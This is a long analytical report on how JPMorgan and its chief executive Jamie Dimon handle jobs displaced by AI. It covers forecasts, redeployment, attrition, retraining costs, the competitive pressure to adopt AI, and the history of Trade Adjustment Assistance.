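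### How the forecasts stand

Lake's forecast is the easiest to check, and the early evidence supports it. Operations staff across the bank fell by about 4% in 2025, twice the pace she predicted for the consumer bank. JPMorgan did not give a separate staffing figure for her division, but accounts per operations employee there rose by 6%. Lake told investors in February that the number of customers had grown by 3% in 2025. If accounts grew at the same rate, her operations staff shrank by almost 3%.

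The outcome will depend on the bank's growth as well as on AI. If accounts per employee keep rising by 6% a year and the number of accounts grows by 3% a year, operations staff will fall by about 13% in five years, and Lake's prediction about jobs will be right. If the number of accounts instead grows by 25% over the five years, in line with her forecast for the business, staff will fall by less than 7%, and her prediction about jobs will be wrong.

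In July Dimon told analysts that Lake had decided to retire after learning that the board would appoint two co-presidents, Doug Petno and Troy Rohrbaugh. Rohrbaugh is taking over the consumer bank from her, so he will decide how hard to pursue the 10%.

Dimon's November forecast has held so far. Headcount rose by about 2,400, or 0.8%, between the end of September 2025 and the end of June 2026. But he set no date by which to judge either that forecast or his July statement.

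Dimon forecast at Davos that JPMorgan would have fewer employees in January 2031, but he did not say how many fewer. Headcount rose by about 2,000 between the end of 2025 and June 2026, so a fall of less than 1% from the June level would be enough to make him right. A recession could cause that fall without AI, and a large acquisition could make the forecast wrong even if AI had removed thousands of jobs. Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, made a riskier forecast in December 2025, when he said his bank expected to have fewer employees in 2026.

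Dimon's prediction about bankers is the hardest to check, because he did not say which categories of bankers he meant and JPMorgan does not publish its hiring by type of job. Front-office hiring was still growing overall in July, so increases elsewhere still outweighed any decline in hiring for some types of bankers.

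## What does the bank do for workers whose jobs AI takes over?

When AI takes over employees' jobs, JPMorgan mainly offers them other jobs at the bank. Dimon also talks about retraining and early retirement, and he expects the bank to handle much of the change through ordinary departures, without layoffs. He has described all this a few sentences at a time, mostly in interviews and replies to analysts.

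### What Dimon has promised

In October 2025, Dimon said that companies were "better off being way ahead of the curve", and Fortune reported that the bank was already redeploying staff. "We always redeploy," he told CNN a month later. In February 2026, he told analysts about the bank's "huge redeployment plans". He added that the bank had discussed them that day and would have to "up that a little bit", according to JPMorganChase's transcript.

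By April, Dimon (2026) was describing the plans in the future tense, writing in *Chairman and CEO Letter to Shareholders* that "our firm will have definitive plans" to support and redeploy affected staff. In July he told analysts that the bank was "preparing to make sure we can retrain our people", according to Webull's transcript.

These statements are compatible if the bank has long had an ordinary process for moving staff and is now working out something specific to AI. But the sentence in the letter only promises that there will be plans. It gives no date or budget, and it does not specify what employees would be entitled to, including how much notice they would get, whether the bank would pay for their retraining, or what would happen to their salaries.

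BenefitsPRO (2026) is more positive, reporting that redeployment was on the agenda the day Dimon spoke to investors and that JPMorgan treats it as an ongoing management function. This is reasonable evidence that managers are working on the problem, but it does not show how many displaced workers are involved.

"Always" was also too strong. In July, Dimon said only that "most of those people" in the areas with the deepest cuts had received job offers, so some presumably had not. Evident (2026) left out this qualification when it wrote that he had moved those affected to different jobs.

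### How redeployment works

A large company should start redeploying workers well before anyone loses a job. Managers estimate which tasks a new system will take over, how many people they will still need, and when. If they know a year ahead, the company can stop hiring into the affected unit, hold suitable vacancies open elsewhere and start training people, but with only a month's notice it can offer just the jobs that are vacant at the time.

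The company then matches people to vacancies. Job titles are a poor guide to what other work someone could do. An employee who reviews suspicious payments, for example, knows how fraud works, can interpret account records and is used to justifying decisions in writing. That person might do well in compliance or in checking the output of a new fraud model. Dimon told analysts that the people AI had displaced were "usually well-trained and highly talented", which should make matching easier.

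Whether a new job is a good match for a redeployed worker depends on the terms of the offer. A company can keep the worker's old salary in place indefinitely, keep it for a year or two, or pay the normal rate for the new job. JPMorgan's full-time employees in Alabama earn at least $41,600 a year, plus benefits worth over $21,000 on average, according to Dimon's letter. If an operations employee earning a hypothetical $60,000 took a branch job at that minimum, their salary would fall by 31%, and the bank could still count them as successfully redeployed.

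Location can be just as important. According to Dimon's letter, the bank's headcount has fallen over a decade from 30,000 to 24,000 in New York City and risen from 26,000 to 32,000 in Texas, leaving the combined total unchanged at 56,000. Dimon blamed New York's taxes and costs, not AI, but a displaced worker in New York may still find that the best vacancy is in Texas. Because JPMorgan also wants its staff in the office full-time, the worker would probably have to move to take the job.

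Some people will turn down the offer of another job because of a partner's job, a sick parent or the pay. The employer then has to decide whether to give them severance pay. If refusing any offer means losing severance, an employee may have to choose between moving 1,500 miles and leaving with nothing. Dimon did not tell analysts how the bank handles refusals. Piepszak's April letter listed benefits from healthcare and childcare to financial coaching, but not severance. The bank may well have a generous policy anyway, since employees would not look for it in a letter to shareholders.

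### What attrition can do

Dimon is counting on attrition to keep layoffs down. In May 2026 he told Bloomberg that it runs at roughly 10% a year, or 25,000 to 30,000 people, according to The Star's *JPMorgan will hire more for AI and fewer bankers, says CEO* (2026). That many departures would be 8% to 9% of the bank's employees, slightly below the 10% he gave. Reuters reported that he thought attrition gave the bank room to manage the changes gradually.

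A small difference in the attrition rate matters over several years. The table shows how a unit of 1,000 people shrinks if the bank replaces nobody who leaves.

| Annual attrition | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 729 | 590 |
| 8% | 920 | 779 | 659 |
| 5% | 950 | 857 | 774 |

With 10% annual attrition and no replacement hiring, the 1,000-job unit would shrink by 41% in five years without layoffs. Attrition alone could therefore produce the 30% to 40% cuts Dimon described in July, but it would take about three and a half to five years. If AI made 400 of the jobs unnecessary in the first year, only 100 people would leave through attrition, and the bank would have to move the other 300 to other jobs or lay them off.

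The 10% is also an average for the whole bank, and people tend to leave call centers much faster than specialist jobs they have held for 20 years. The workers who leave are not necessarily the ones the bank no longer needs. A manager who needs fewer routine checkers may instead lose the two employees who understand the old system, because they can most easily find work elsewhere.

A bigger weakness is that attrition depends on other employers, because people resign when they have somewhere to go. If AI causes many companies to stop hiring at once, fewer of JPMorgan's employees will leave, just when the bank needs them to. At an attrition rate of 5%, the unit of 1,000 would still have 774 people after five years, 184 more than at 10%. Attrition therefore works worst in the situation Dimon warned about at Davos.

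Early retirement could make up some of the difference. Employers typically offer older staff money or a better pension to leave, so some people go who would otherwise have stayed. This helps a 62-year-old with savings but does little for a displaced worker of 35. Dimon mentioned early retirement to Bloomberg as an option but did not say the bank had offered it to anyone because of AI.

### Who pays for a gentle reduction

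Attrition protects current employees at the expense of future applicants. To stay at 1,000 people, the unit would have to replace 100 a year, or 500 over five years. If it replaces nobody, it ends up with 410 fewer jobs, but 500 people miss the chance to be hired. The Miami Herald similarly described Dimon's approach as a reshaping of "who gets a job offer in the first place".

Many of those 500 would have been young, because people often enter a company through routine work. They are hard to help because the bank never hired them and nobody knows who they are. A bank can invite a displaced claims processor to a meeting about other jobs, but it has no such way to reach these people, and they don't benefit from retraining or early retirement for existing staff.

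The loss may eventually hurt the bank as well. Piepszak wrote with pride that associate bankers at JPMorgan become market directors and that interns go on to lead big businesses. A unit that hires nobody for five years has no employees with one to five years' experience, except transfers, so it will have fewer people to promote later and its remaining staff will be older.

### Are there enough vacancies?

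Departures also help redeployment, because when someone leaves a job the bank still needs, that job opens up for another worker. The bank's headcount rose by 1,279 in 2025, according to JPMorganChase's financial highlights. If 25,000 to 30,000 people left that year, the bank must have brought in roughly 26,000 to 31,000 from outside, including any who came with acquisitions.

The bank also fills many jobs internally, including about one-third of them in 2021. At that rate, it would have made another 13,000 to 16,000 appointments this way in 2025. Many would have been promotions, which create another vacancy. The bank often hires an outsider for the last vacancy in the chain, but a displaced worker could take that job instead.

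These numbers are large compared with the likely number of displaced workers. Even if all 150,000 people in the operating and call centers counted as operations staff, a 4% reduction would remove 6,000 jobs, and attrition could cover those without anyone having to change roles. The total number of vacancies is therefore probably not the obstacle.

Outside data on vacancies are less reliable than they look. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does JPMorgan Chase have?* (2026) counted 90,087 new job postings by the bank in 2025, about twice as many as the positions it filled, going by the estimates above. A company may advertise a job twice or withdraw it. Revelio Labs also puts the bank's 2026 headcount at 332,177, almost 12,000 more than the bank reported for June.

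Suitable vacancies are harder to find because much of the growth is in jobs that deal with clients. In 2025, according to Dimon's letter, the bank added 294 advisers in its consumer business, 326 client advisers in its private bank and 299 senior bankers who serve companies. Most of these 919 jobs would require licenses, experience or existing relationships with clients.

New branches offer more realistic openings. The bank will expand from 14 branches in Alabama to 35 by 2030, as part of an effort it expects to create more than 170 jobs. A former operations employee might learn branch work fairly quickly, but the job would suit only those who live nearby, enjoy dealing with customers and can manage on the pay.

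The results of the bank's annual staff survey, which leaked in 2025, give a little evidence of how employees see their chances of moving to other jobs within the bank. Employees rated internal career opportunities lower than the year before, according to MarketBeat (2025). The survey drew replies from 284,000 people, or 90% of the workforce. In response to the results, Dimon and Robin Leopold, the head of human resources, said that the bank prioritized "career mobility".

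The result came soon after the bank ordered staff back to the office full-time, which could have lowered scores on other questions too. It also covers everyone, not just displaced workers. Few American bank employees belong to a union, so they rarely have an independent organization that could collect the experiences of people whose jobs were eliminated.

### Learning to use AI and learning another job

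Piepszak promised that the bank would "upskill, reskill and redeploy" its people. Upskilling usually means improving people's skills for the work they already do, and reskilling means preparing them for a different kind of work. The AI training she mentioned is upskilling. She also listed tuition assistance, "where applicable", but did not say who qualifies, how much the bank pays or how many people use it. She did not say how many employees had taken AI training or how many hours they spent on it.

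Learning to use AI can help an employee without making their job safer. A fraud reviewer might spend an afternoon learning to summarize account histories with LLM Suite, and then be able to review 12 cases a day instead of 10. If all the reviewers do the same and the number of cases stays constant, the training leaves the bank needing a sixth fewer of them. Each reviewer still has a good reason to attend, because the bank is more likely to keep those who can use the new tools, and other employers will want the skill too.

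Dimon's truck drivers need training for a different job. Learning to plan routes with AI would make them better drivers, but it wouldn't help once trucks drive themselves. In Dimon's example, they can find other work, but at a fraction of their old pay. Retraining would solve this only if it led to a much better-paid job, and that could take months or years of study, during which they would need an income.

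JPMorgan could afford to pay its own displaced workers while they retrain. Six months of full-time training for 1,000 workers, with pay at a rate of $60,000 a year and $10,000 per person for courses, would cost $40 million, or about 0.2% of the bank's 2026 technology budget.

Knowing what to train them for is harder. A few years ago, a claims processor might have seemed a good candidate for a programming course, but AI now writes a lot of code. The bank knows more than its employees about which jobs it plans to automate next, so it is better placed to steer them away from retraining for work that AI may also take over. To do that, it would have to be candid about its plans, including with the people in the jobs it plans to automate.

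JPMorgan already supports training for new occupations outside the bank. Dimon writes in his letter that, with the bank's help, the nonprofit Alabama Possible is working with community colleges to expand eight programs for adults in aviation, steel and aerospace, and is supporting courses for heating and cooling technicians and electricity line workers. The bank describes this as help for the local economy, not for its own displaced staff. But Dimon also writes that there is a huge shortage of workers for many well-paying jobs, both white-collar and blue-collar. One of these may be the best next job for some displaced bank employees, and a program that only moves people within the bank would not help them get it.

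### What outsiders would need to know

Standard Chartered, a British bank, has been more specific than JPMorgan about job cuts. In May 2026 its chief executive, Bill Winters, said the bank was replacing "lower-value human capital" with technology and would eliminate 8,000 support roles over four years. Dimon defended Winters, a friend, but called the phrase "an inartful way to say something". Dimon has spoken more respectfully about displaced workers, but he has not told JPMorgan's employees the number, type or timing of any job cuts.

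To judge whether redeployment works, outsiders would need to follow people from the old job to the next one.

| Information | What it would show | What Dimon told analysts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people displaced, by type of work | How large the problem is | The bank has displaced people |
| Share offered another job | How far the promise to redeploy extends | "Most", in the areas with deep cuts |
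| Share who accepted | Whether the offers were realistic | Not given |
| Pay and location before and after | Whether people had to take a step down | Not given |
| Share still employed a year later | Whether the new jobs lasted | Not given |
| Terms for everybody else | How those who left were treated | Not given |

The first number is hard to define. If an employee resigns because they expect AI to take over their job, the bank will record ordinary attrition, even if it then abolishes the job. The bank would therefore have to report the number of jobs eliminated alongside the number of workers displaced. Otherwise, a unit could make its record look better by waiting for worried employees to leave.

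The bank should also compare redeployed workers' pay with that of similar employees whose jobs AI did not affect. If a redeployed worker's annual pay rises from $60,000 to $61,000 but those employees now earn $63,000, the move has left the worker $2,000 behind. The comparison should include people who left the bank, because otherwise it would cover only those for whom redeployment had worked.

JPMorgan's payroll records should already contain most of this information for the people who stayed, and the bank could survey those who left. A rival would learn little about JPMorgan's technology from the share of displaced workers who accepted another job, or from what they earned a year later. Dimon's reason for not breaking down the bank's AI spending, his worry about helping competitors, is therefore much weaker here.

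## Could JPMorgan slow down alone, and has it sought rules for everyone?

Competition could explain why JPMorgan adopts AI quickly while its chief executive worries about the pace. If a bank that waits loses customers to its rivals, its managers can sincerely want every bank to slow down and still refuse to do so first. Only a rule that binds all banks would then change the pace.

Dimon has made most of the points in this argument but has not connected them. At Davos he said the bank would use AI regardless, because competitors and other countries would. In his April letter, he writes that he wants to implement AI "properly and fast" and that the bank's success depends on its ability to "move very quickly and nimbly". He also accepts in the letter that AI may spread faster than workers can adapt to it.

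### Why no bank wants to wait

Suppose JPMorgan has one rival, and each bank must decide whether to adopt AI now or wait. The table shows each bank's annual profit. The numbers are invented to illustrate the logic.

| | Rival waits | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **JPMorgan waits** | $10 billion each | JPMorgan $7 billion, rival $12 billion |
| **JPMorgan adopts** | JPMorgan $12 billion, rival $7 billion | $10 billion each |

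JPMorgan earns $2 billion more by adopting if the rival waits, and $3 billion more if the rival adopts. The rival faces the same choice, so both adopt, and each earns $10 billion, the same as if both had waited. Customers get better or cheaper services, and some employees lose their jobs.

In this example, a rule that made both banks wait would not reduce their profits, so they could accept it fairly easily. Customers would be worse off, because they would wait longer for the improvements.

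The rule would have to cover more than banks, though. Dimon writes that JPMorgan tracks over a hundred financial technology companies, and he names Block, Revolut and Stripe among the most successful. If a US rule covered only US banks, JPMorgan would have to wait while these companies adopted AI, which is the $7 billion outcome in the table. The banks could not safely make a private pact instead, because competitors that agree to hold back a technology risk breaking antitrust law.

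Waiting is also riskier in trading than in consumer banking. A trading client can send the next order to another bank within seconds. Households move their money much less readily, and about 81% of Chase's consumer checking accounts belong to people who use it as their main bank. Few would leave because another bank processes fraud claims a little faster. The competition argument is therefore weaker in the consumer bank, where Lake forecast a 10% fall in operations staff.

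### Who keeps the gains from AI?

In July, Dimon told analysts that customers would be the "ultimate beneficiary" of AI, according to AllMind's transcript. His evidence was that computers had not given banks profit margins of 80%. If AI cut the cost of handling a payment from $1.00 to 80 cents, the first bank to use it would keep the 20 cents. Once its rivals had the same technology, one of them would lower its price to win business, and the others would follow until customers had most of the saving.

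This shows that banks did not keep all the gains, but they may still have kept a good deal. JPMorgan's return on tangible common equity, which compares its profit with the capital shareholders have in the business, was 15% in 2005, 13% in 2015 and 20% in 2025. Interest rates, mergers and market share also affect this return, so it can't show how much the bank kept from technology alone. Still, customers clearly did not get every gain the bank made in those 20 years.

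Other bankers expect to keep some of the gains from AI. *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (Almazora, 2026) cited a survey of bank executives by the investment firm D.A. Davidson, in which banks with more than $50 billion in assets expected AI to cut their expenses by 5.6% and raise their revenue by 3.1%. JPMorgan spent 52 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2025, so those two changes would raise its profit before tax and credit losses by about an eighth. If competition forced banks to pass the whole saving on to customers through lower prices, revenue would probably grow less. But these figures are mostly hopes, since only 11% of the banks surveyed said they could already measure the savings.

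Dimon and the surveyed bankers could both be right if competition takes several years to erode an early adopter's gains from AI. The early adopter would have most of its displaced workers to support during those years, and it could afford to help them from those gains, though shareholders might want the money.

### Adopting quickly and cutting jobs slowly

The competition argument applies better to adopting AI than to cutting jobs. A bank can cut jobs more gradually, and its customers would still get the faster service.

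If JPMorgan kept 1,000 displaced workers at an assumed cost of $150,000 each, it would pay $150 million a year, or 0.14% of the roughly $107.5 billion of expenses it expects for 2026. In the two-bank example, JPMorgan would earn $9.85 billion if it adopted AI and kept these workers, compared with $7 billion if it waited while its rival adopted AI. The calculation assumes the workers do nothing useful, but most could probably help a busy team or train for another job.

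In July, JPMorgan raised its 2026 expense forecast by $2.5 billion, enough to pay almost 17,000 people at the same rate. But most of that increase came with extra revenue, which the bank wouldn't get from keeping people who don't have enough work.

The cost of keeping displaced workers would also grow as AI spreads. If AI displaced another 1,000 people every year and 10% of those the bank had kept left annually, the bank would be paying about 4,100 of them by the fifth year. That would cost $610 million, or 0.6% of its expenses. If AI displaced a tenth of the 150,000 people in the operating and call centers at once, keeping them all would cost $2.25 billion a year, more than the $2 billion a year that Dimon said AI saved the bank.

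If JPMorgan cut its expenses by the 5.6% that large banks expect, it would save about $6 billion a year, equal to the cost of 40,000 workers at $150,000 each. A bank that kept everyone whose work AI had taken over could lose much of that saving, while its rivals used theirs to lower prices. JPMorgan can therefore slow down alone while few people are affected. Competition would make this much harder in the scenario that worries Dimon, in which AI displaces many people quickly.

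A rule for everyone would solve that problem. In Davos, Dimon said the bank would agree to limits on layoffs if society depended on it, but he preferred local incentives for companies to retrain workers and slow down. One bank can accept an incentive even if its rivals do not, as long as the payment covers its extra cost. Taxpayers would then bear that cost, so the important question is how much they would pay.

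If trucking companies could replace all 2 million drivers today but instead cut 400,000 jobs at the start of each year, they would provide a total of 4 million extra years of work. At the $150,000 a year Dimon gave in Davos, the wages would come to $600 billion. Companies and their customers might pay part of this, but a local government could not pay much of it.

### What JPMorgan has asked the government to do

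Dimon's April letter proposes two measures that he links to helping displaced workers. The first is to double the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the income of low-paid workers. A worker who earns $18,000 and has two children can receive up to $7,152 a year, while one without children can receive at most $649. He would also remove the child requirement and pay the credit monthly.

This could help people who end up in badly paid jobs, but a monthly credit tied to wages would pay nothing to a displaced worker who was studying full-time. It would also replace only a small part of a large loss. The pay of Dimon's truck driver falls from $150,000 to $25,000, and even doubling the maximum credit to $14,304 would make up about 11% of the difference.

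His second proposal is more training for jobs that employers need to fill, such as courses of 12 to 24 weeks in cybersecurity, nursing or advanced manufacturing that would count toward a degree. He writes that this needs no new investment because the country already spends almost $1 trillion a year on schools. That money might be enough for teenagers, but a 50-year-old claims processor with a mortgage would also need an income during the course. Dimon wants the government to ask every school to report what jobs its students get and what they earn. JPMorgan could publish the same information about the workers it redeploys.

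He names no bill that would carry out either proposal. His passage on AI also doesn't mention the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner had introduced five months earlier. It would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Supporting such a bill would be an easy way for a bank to help the country prepare, since governments can hardly respond to job losses without counting them.

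Dimon is far more specific about bank regulation. He proposes a legal cap, perhaps 5%, on depositors' losses of uninsured money when a bank fails. He also objects to a proposed capital surcharge of about 5.0%, comparing it with the bank's 3.5% in 2015. On the July call he listed "four obvious changes" that regulators should make, and Barnum urged analysts to read the bank's comment letter on one of them. This contrast is not surprising, since the bank has decades of experience with these rules and a lot of money at stake, but it shows how JPMorgan behaves when it wants a particular rule.

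The bank has access to policymakers. Dimon counts in his letter 396 trips to Washington over ten years and about 300 visits to regulators, administration officials and members of Congress. Lobbying reports would show only part of what the bank asks for, because federal law requires companies to disclose the issues and bills they lobby on but not which side they take.

JPMorgan is also represented by the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives that Dimon chaired from 2017 to 2019. In comments on the US government's AI plan, the Roundtable asked for federal law to override state AI rules that create a "fragmented regulatory environment", according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Such a law could prevent states from setting their own limits on how employers use AI, but states could still offer employers incentives, so the request does not directly conflict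 with Dimon's preference for local action. The Roundtable speaks for many companies, so its position is weak evidence of what JPMorgan wants.

The bank has a longer record of paying for job training. It announced $250 million in grants over five years in 2013, and $350 million over the following five in 2019. "Careers and skills" is one of the six areas of its new American Dream Initiative. The initiative aims to support 10 million small businesses and reach 5 million people and businesses with financial education, but Dimon's letter gives no numerical target for training.

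A project much like the one Dimon described has started with a competitor as its main corporate sponsor. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) announced in June that the former commerce secretary and the former governor of Indiana would bring together governors, employers and training organizations to prepare workers for AI. According to Fortune (2026), the group is considering changes to corporate taxes and other incentives to keep people in work. This is close to the "system of incentives" Dimon called for in March.

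Campus Technology's *AI Giants Back Nonprofit Focused on Workforce Transition* (2026) reported that RAISE US had more than $500 million in commitments toward its $1 billion goal and that Bank of America was its primary corporate sponsor. Fortune named 12 participating organizations, including Amazon, Mastercard and General Motors. JPMorgan was not among them, but the list was incomplete.

Even $1 billion would retrain only a small share of the workers displaced in a crisis. If six months of retraining costs $40,000 per person, including $30,000 in pay, that would cover 25,000 people. Retraining all 2 million truck drivers in Dimon's example would cost $80 billion.

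### The coalition Dimon did build

In August 2026, Almazora, citing Reuters, reported that Dimon had personally called the heads of major banks and technology firms to invite them to join a coalition on AI risks. More than 40 companies had joined. The coalition is about security rather than jobs, the issue on which Dimon wanted business and government to cooperate.

It grew out of the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which JPMorgan helped to set up. In May, Geller (2026) described the group's biggest goal in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* as changing how the country plans for a major cybersecurity crisis. In September, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) named Dimon as its chair and listed seven aims, none of which concerns jobs. The aims include fixing vulnerabilities that language models create, making open-source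 software safer and recovering faster from attacks.

Dimon's warnings in October were about security too. 金融界's *摩根大通CEO戴蒙：Mythos出现后AI带来的风险上升十倍，并暴露未知漏洞* (2026), an AI-generated summary on a Chinese financial website, reported him as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model had increased the risks from AI tenfold and exposed unknown vulnerabilities. The source is weak, but its account fits his July remark that Mythos was like giving "ballistic missiles to individuals". A week after the summary, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026) reported his warning about security and liability when customers give AI agents access to their accounts.

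The coalition is still relevant to jobs because its members include the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo and Capital One. Dimon has therefore shown that he can bring his main rivals together over a risk from AI.

Security is easier for them to agree on, however. An attack on one bank can spread to others or frighten their customers, so each bank benefits when its rivals are better protected. But a bank that delays job cuts pays the cost itself, and its rivals may gain. Security is also more urgent. Almazora reported that recent cyberattacks on water systems in Minnesota and other states had added to the pressure for cooperation, while Dimon describes mass job losses from AI only as a possibility.

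In November, JPMorgan and six other companies founded America's AI Deployer Council, which wants businesses that use AI to have more influence over AI policy. *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026) describes two of the council's concerns: AI developers must report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models, and suddenly shutting down an unsafe model could disrupt companies that depend on it.

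The council wants to change how people think about AI and jobs. John Bailey, an adviser to the group, told Mills that companies needed to do a better job of "surfacing the real benefits". Mills mentions no proposal from the council for retraining or slower job cuts. FedEx, which employs many truck drivers, is a member, so the council could be a good place to discuss Dimon's trucking example. It would be less useful for negotiating a pact among banks, because JPMorgan is the only bank in it.

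### Did Trade Adjustment Assistance fail?

In Davos, Dimon agreed that Trade Adjustment Assistance, the model for his list of remedies, had failed, but he did not explain why in detail. His April letter describes the damage the program was supposed to limit. Manufacturing jobs fell from 18 million in 1990 to 13 million, and the losses from trade were concentrated in certain places and led to depression and divorce.

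Congress created the program in 1962 and expanded it in 1974. Before laid-off workers could get help, a group of them, or their employer or union, had to petition the Labor Department. An investigator then checked whether imports or a move of production abroad had contributed to the job losses. If the department approved the petition, each worker in the group could apply.

The program paid for retraining and for some of the costs of looking for work and moving. In its later years, workers in full-time training could receive income support for up to 130 weeks, including ordinary unemployment insurance. Those aged 50 or over could instead choose wage insurance, which paid half the difference if their new job paid less than the old one, up to $10,000 over two years. For much of its history the program excluded most service workers, so a bank employee whose job moved to India would usually have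 received nothing. Its authority to approve new groups of workers lapsed in July 2022.

The research firm Mathematica reached the most negative conclusions about the program, in a 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department. It compared participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment insurance. Four years after losing their jobs, participants were still earning less than the comparison group, and Mathematica estimated that the program cost society about $54,000 more per participant than it produced in benefits.

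Six years later, the economist Benjamin Hyman reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a study of about 300,000 workers. Some of the department's investigators approved more petitions than others, and workers had little control over which one handled their case. Hyman could therefore compare workers who were much alike except that some got a lenient investigator and others a strict one. He found that approval raised workers' earnings by about $50,000 in total over ten years. The annual advantage had disappeared by the tenth year, so the training seems to have lost its value.

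Hyman's comparison is probably fairer. Mathematica's comparison group included people who had lost their jobs for other reasons and whose industries might have started hiring again. Many participants also finished training during the 2008–2009 recession, when even useful skills might not have led to a job. Four years is a short time to judge a program that could keep people in training for two of them. However, Hyman's result applies mainly to borderline cases, since any investigator would have approved the most obvious ones.

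Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive later compared workers just above and below the wage insurance's age limit and found that those who qualified returned to work sooner. The extra taxes and lower benefit payments covered the program's cost. Wage insurance might suit a bank employee who moves from a $60,000 job to one at $41,600, but the maximum payment would replace 4% of the $250,000 that Dimon's truck driver would lose over two years.

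The program's limited reach may have been a bigger weakness than its training. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2013 that competition from Chinese imports increased disability payments more than thirty times as much as it increased Trade Adjustment Assistance. Many people who lost work because of trade evidently got help elsewhere, and disability benefits generally discourage a return to work.

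Deciding who qualifies would be even harder in a version for AI. An investigator can look up import figures or confirm that a factory moved to Mexico. It is much harder to separate AI's part in a job cut from that of a hiring limit or a reorganization. A program open to all displaced workers would avoid this problem, but it would cost more and still miss the applicants a bank never hires.

### Helping workers or limiting employers

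The best case for Dimon's approach is that it helps people without blocking useful technology. RAISE US takes a similar approach, and Hyman's results suggest that retraining can help workers. Dimon's letter also gives a reason to distrust rules that protect particular jobs. He argues that the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between US ports for American vessels, was meant to preserve jobs but "basically destroyed" the country's merchant fleet. He was writing about industrial policy, but a strict limit on bank layoffs could similarly push business toward companies it did not cover.

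The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) contains a letter from groups including the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions. They warned that employers' use of AI could threaten workers' rights and livelihoods without "appropriate guardrails". The letter was not a reply to Dimon, but it points to a gap in his proposals. Retraining and tax credits help workers after an employer has decided to cut their jobs, but give them no say in that decision. Dimon has also claimed that customers receive the gains from AI, a distinction The Next Web called "academic" for employees in the units that shrank by 30% to 40%.

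Incentives could also pay companies for what they would have done anyway. With attrition of 10% a year, JPMorgan could shrink a unit by 41% over five years without laying anybody off. If a city paid the bank to spread the same reduction over five years, the workers might gain nothing. To avoid wasting its money, the city would need to know how quickly the bank had planned to cut the jobs, and the bank would have a reason to overstate that speed.
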